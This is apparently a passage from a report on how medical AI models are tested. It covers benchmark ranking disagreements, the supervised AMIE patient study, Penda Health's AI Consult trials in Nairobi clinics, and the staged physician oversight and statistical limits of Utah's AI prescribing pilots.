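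BRIDGE and MIRA both use real records, yet their headline scores are about 45 and 88. In the Boston emergency study, a model working from real records outperformed two experienced physicians. "It works with the messy real-world data," Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Models working from real text were good at naming a patient's main diagnosis but poor at assigning codes, and a single score for "real-world performance" doesn't show that difference.

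### Do the tests agree on the best model?

The same models sometimes do best on both multiple-choice questions and graded free-text answers. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools made for clinicians. The general models did better on questions from both MedQA, which is multiple-choice, and HealthBench, which grades free-text answers. HealthBench may be slightly unfair to the clinical tools, since most of its conversations are with patients.

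Rankings on fixed-answer and open-ended tasks match less closely among the strongest models. Medmarks combines 30 medical benchmarks and divides them into these two groups. A program can check the fixed answers, while AI models grade the open-ended ones. The fixed-answer group includes MedQA and other tasks, such as medical calculations. Warner and colleagues ranked models by how often they beat other models. Eight of the top twelve on fixed answers were also tested on the open-ended tasks, and the table ranks only those eight.

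| Model | Rank on fixed answers | Rank on open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.14, so for these eight models the fixed-answer ranking did not predict the open-ended one. Their fixed-answer results were close together, so small differences could change their order. Across a wider range of ability the two rankings are more similar, and the three lowest-ranked models on the open-ended tasks were all outside the fixed-answer top twelve.

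The AI judges may have influenced the ranking on open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini helped to mark almost all of these tasks, and two of the three OpenAI models in the table rank higher on them than on fixed answers. But Baichuan M3, a medical model from a Chinese company, climbed four places with no such link to a judge, and Gemini 3 Pro fell six places even though another Gemini model was the second judge on many of the tasks. The difference matters to a hospital choosing a model by rank, because Gemini 3 Pro comes first on fixed answers and GPT-5.2 comes first on open-ended tasks.

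## Do any of these tests predict how a system performs in a clinic?

If two tests rank AI systems differently, nobody can yet tell a hospital which ranking better matches results with real patients. The main studies of live care have each followed a single system, so they can't be used to compare rankings. They do show what changes when a system moves from testing to patient care.

Everyday work is the top level of Miller's pyramid. A doctor might choose the right scan for the woman with the swollen calf in a written exam, and again in front of an examiner, but still send her home without it when the waiting room is full and the scanner is busy.

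### How hospitals judge trainees

Supervisors usually assess trainees at this level by watching them work. In the mini clinical evaluation exercise, which the American Board of Internal Medicine developed in the 1990s, a supervisor observes a trainee with a real patient for 15 to 20 minutes, rates skills such as history-taking and judgement, and then gives feedback. One encounter is weak evidence, for the same reason that one OSCE station is, so several supervisors rate each trainee over encounters with many patients.

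Supervisors also have to decide how much a trainee may do alone. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed in 2005 that they decide this separately for each task, such as treating a blood clot in the leg. His scheme has five levels:

1. The trainee only watches.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the task with a supervisor nearby, who checks the work.
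4. The trainee works alone.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A trainee might be at level 4 for blood clots and level 2 for breaking bad news.

Supervisors' judgements don't always predict results well, as Gray and colleagues found with ratings at the end of residency. But supervision also protects patients, because the supervisor can step in when the trainee makes a mistake.

### AMIE with real patients

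Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AMIE under something like level 2 supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor.

A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was at risk of harm, became distressed because of the AI or asked to stop. Afterwards the physician corrected any errors with the patient, and the clinician at the appointment received a transcript and summary.

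No supervisor stopped a chat. For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, three internists read the medical records eight weeks later and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 88 patients (90%). It was among the top three for 73 patients (about 75%) and first for 55 (56%).

These figures depend partly on the clinicians' judgement. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group. The clinicians had also received AMIE's list before the appointment, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it. If the list influenced a clinician's diagnosis, AMIE got credit for matching its own suggestion. This can't explain most of the result, because AMIE's accuracy was also high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

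AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Physicians compared these plans with the clinicians' plans without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, say this gap is to be expected. AMIE couldn't examine the patients or see their medical records, and the clinicians knew how their own clinic worked. That is a reasonable explanation, but a system used in the same way in another clinic would have the same disadvantages.

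The result is less favourable to AMIE than its tests with patient-actors, in which specialists rated its plans above the doctors' on many scales. This version of AMIE ran on a newer language model, so a weaker model is unlikely to be the reason. The doctors' working conditions probably matter more. In the earlier studies they exchanged typed messages with strangers, while here they worked in their own clinic with the patient's records and could also use AMIE's transcript. AMIE could take a history and name likely diagnoses, as the tests with actors had suggested, but those tests seem to have overstated its advantage over doctors working normally.

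### What live supervision hides

Supervisors spoke up three times without stopping the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that the date of a past operation was in the future.

Two of the three remarks were about urgency, which the models in the Oxford trial also judged poorly. We can't tell what those two patients would have done if nobody had been watching.

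The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. They already had appointments, so they didn't have to decide from the chat whether to see a doctor. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the study excluded people with mental health complaints, known pregnancies or a primary language other than English. It also excluded anyone who could only use a phone. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

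Even so, real patients did things that scripted actors don't. Two had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

The study took place in one clinic and had no control group. Clinicians said the transcripts helped them prepare, but the study can't show whether patients got better care than they would have without AMIE.

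### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Controlled studies of models in live care are still rare. The two largest in this report come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red one shows a warning that the clinician has to read before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

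*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed visit records for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
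| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

We can use the last column to estimate how common errors were without the tool. Avoiding one treatment error every 13.9 visits lowers the error rate by about 7.2 percentage points. If that is a 13% relative reduction, then about 55% of visits without the tool had a treatment error.

Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Most of the errors evidently didn't stop people from feeling better, at least in the short term, so a tool could prevent many errors with little visible effect on recovery.

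The study wasn't a randomised trial, and its researchers included employees of Penda and OpenAI. A trial by mostly different researchers followed. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves results for patients.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported that trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

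| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) |

The unadjusted rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. Neither difference was significant. The adjustment probably matters so much because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped somewhat or made no difference.

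The trial found clearer improvements in clinicians' work. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating were 74% greater with AI Consult for the recorded diagnosis and 71% greater for the treatment plan. But the experts judged the care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care.

### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

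Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision was unjustified 71.6% of the time. In the Oxford trial, members of the public also failed to use much of the correct information a model gave them. Medical training evidently doesn't remove this problem, although busy clinicians may have had practical reasons for their decisions that they didn't record in their notes.

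Both trials included GPT-4o. In Oxford, people using a model did no better than the control group, while at Penda clinicians made better decisions, at least according to the visit records. GPT-4o's exam score can't explain the difference, because only the users and the software around the model differed. Penda's experience with an earlier version of the tool also suggests that design matters. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

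The trial couldn't show whether the tool prevents or causes rare, serious harm. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to AI Consult. But Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

Fourteen days is also too short to reveal some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician named Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her spot a child's condition. A specialist confirmed it, and the child may need surgery. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A missed diagnosis like this might not cause a visible treatment failure for months.

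GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so a clinic with weaker oversight might have more to gain. Neither possibility makes clinicians more likely to follow the advice.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system recommends a treatment.

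Utah has relaxed its usual rules for 12 months. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), this isn't an endorsement, and Nolla can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm.

The task is deliberately narrow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

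Supervision loosens in three stages, as it does for a trainee. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the numbers:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
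| 3 | After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A severe adverse event at any stage would pause the system's independent prescribing and restore full physician review.

### What each stage can detect

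Suppose the system seriously harms a proportion *p* of patients. The chance that *n* patients all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became very unlikely, using 5% as the cutoff:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if 100 patients come to no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without harm, the limit falls to 0.6%.

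The same formula gives the chance that reviewers would see at least one case of a serious error, assuming that they recognise it when they see it:

| True rate of the error | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first stage is therefore good at catching common faults, but even the second would probably miss an error that affects one patient in a thousand. Missing such an error may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be much harder to accept for the blood thinner that the woman with the clot needs, because one dangerous dose in a thousand could kill people.

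A first stage without harm to patients is also weak evidence that the system would be safe on its own. Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it, so they should catch many of the dangerous ones. This stage mainly measures how often the physicians agree with the system. If they agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be between about 89% and 98%.

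High agreement may also be easy to achieve. If physicians would give nearly every eligible patient one of the same few creams, a system could match them most of the time even if it were bad at spotting the exceptions. The state would learn more from reading the five disagreements than from the 95% figure.

The second stage is the first real test of the system prescribing by itself. Physicians review every case, but a patient may have been using the wrong treatment for a week before they do.

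In the third stage, a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any one bad prescription. Physicians will still look at the case if the patient reports a side effect, but probably not if the patient has a different skin disease from the one being treated, gets no better and cancels the subscription. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, a year of monthly samples would contain 1,200 cases, and finding no serious harm in any of them would lower the upper limit on the rate of serious harm to 0.25%.

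That calculation assumes the system stays the same all year, but developers often change the underlying model. In the AMIE study, for example, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the chats had become too slow. The study had no safety stops in 100 conversations, so the true rate could be up to 3%. But if the two models differ in safety, each was tested in only about 50 conversations, and the true rate for each could be up to 6%.

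A supervisor who has watched a resident treat 50 patients can assume that the same person will treat the next one. An AI system may be updated after it has been observed, so a regulator has to decide which updates are large enough to require observing it again from the start.

### What regulators accepted as evidence

The evidence Utah accepted is best documented for its first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic gave regulators a comparison of its system's treatment plans with physicians' plans in 500 urgent care cases. The plans matched in all but four cases (99.2%), and state officials said the analysis helped inform their decision.

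This is closer to clinical work than an exam score is, but it tested the choice of treatment for a new complaint. The state authorised a different task, deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years. Generalising from one task to the other is an example of what Kane called extrapolation, and it needs its own evidence. The company also produced the figure itself.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). TechTarget reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended because renewing a prescription can mean adjusting the dose and checking for side effects and new drug interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing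 every recommendation.

Doctronic could originally move to the pilot's second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average little more than one per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the requirement to 250 within each group of medications before that group can advance. By the rule of three, a group with no harm in 250 renewals could still have a harm rate of up to 1.2%.

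About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. This standard is more informative than a fixed 95% because it allows for cases in which good doctors differ, but it doesn't measure whether patients stayed well.

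Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the acne pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The value of that testing depends on how the company chose the cases and who decided the right answers.

Utah's public account of how it vets these systems doesn't include exam scores. Outside clinicians and a working group from the medical board review each proposal, and the company then revises its safeguards. New proposals will also go to independent evaluators. A doctor has to pass the licensing exam before working without supervision, but Utah has let these systems start supervised work on a narrow task with no stated exam requirement. The lack of a requirement makes sense because MedQA scores now differ little among the best models. Utah's agreements cover only state rules, and the US Food and Drug Administration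 keeps its authority over medical software.

Some doctors think the state has effectively licensed a machine. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the change in PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* as "giving something that is not human a medical license". The state disagrees, because every prescription is issued under the licence of a human physician, who remains responsible for it.

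The State of Utah presentation lists several long-term options for regulating such systems. One is a licence that includes a "digital residency", in which the state monitors the system's supervised work. Another is to require evidence from structured clinical trials. A digital residency could reveal common errors and show how often physicians agree with the system, but without a comparison group it couldn't show whether patients do better than they would with ordinary care.
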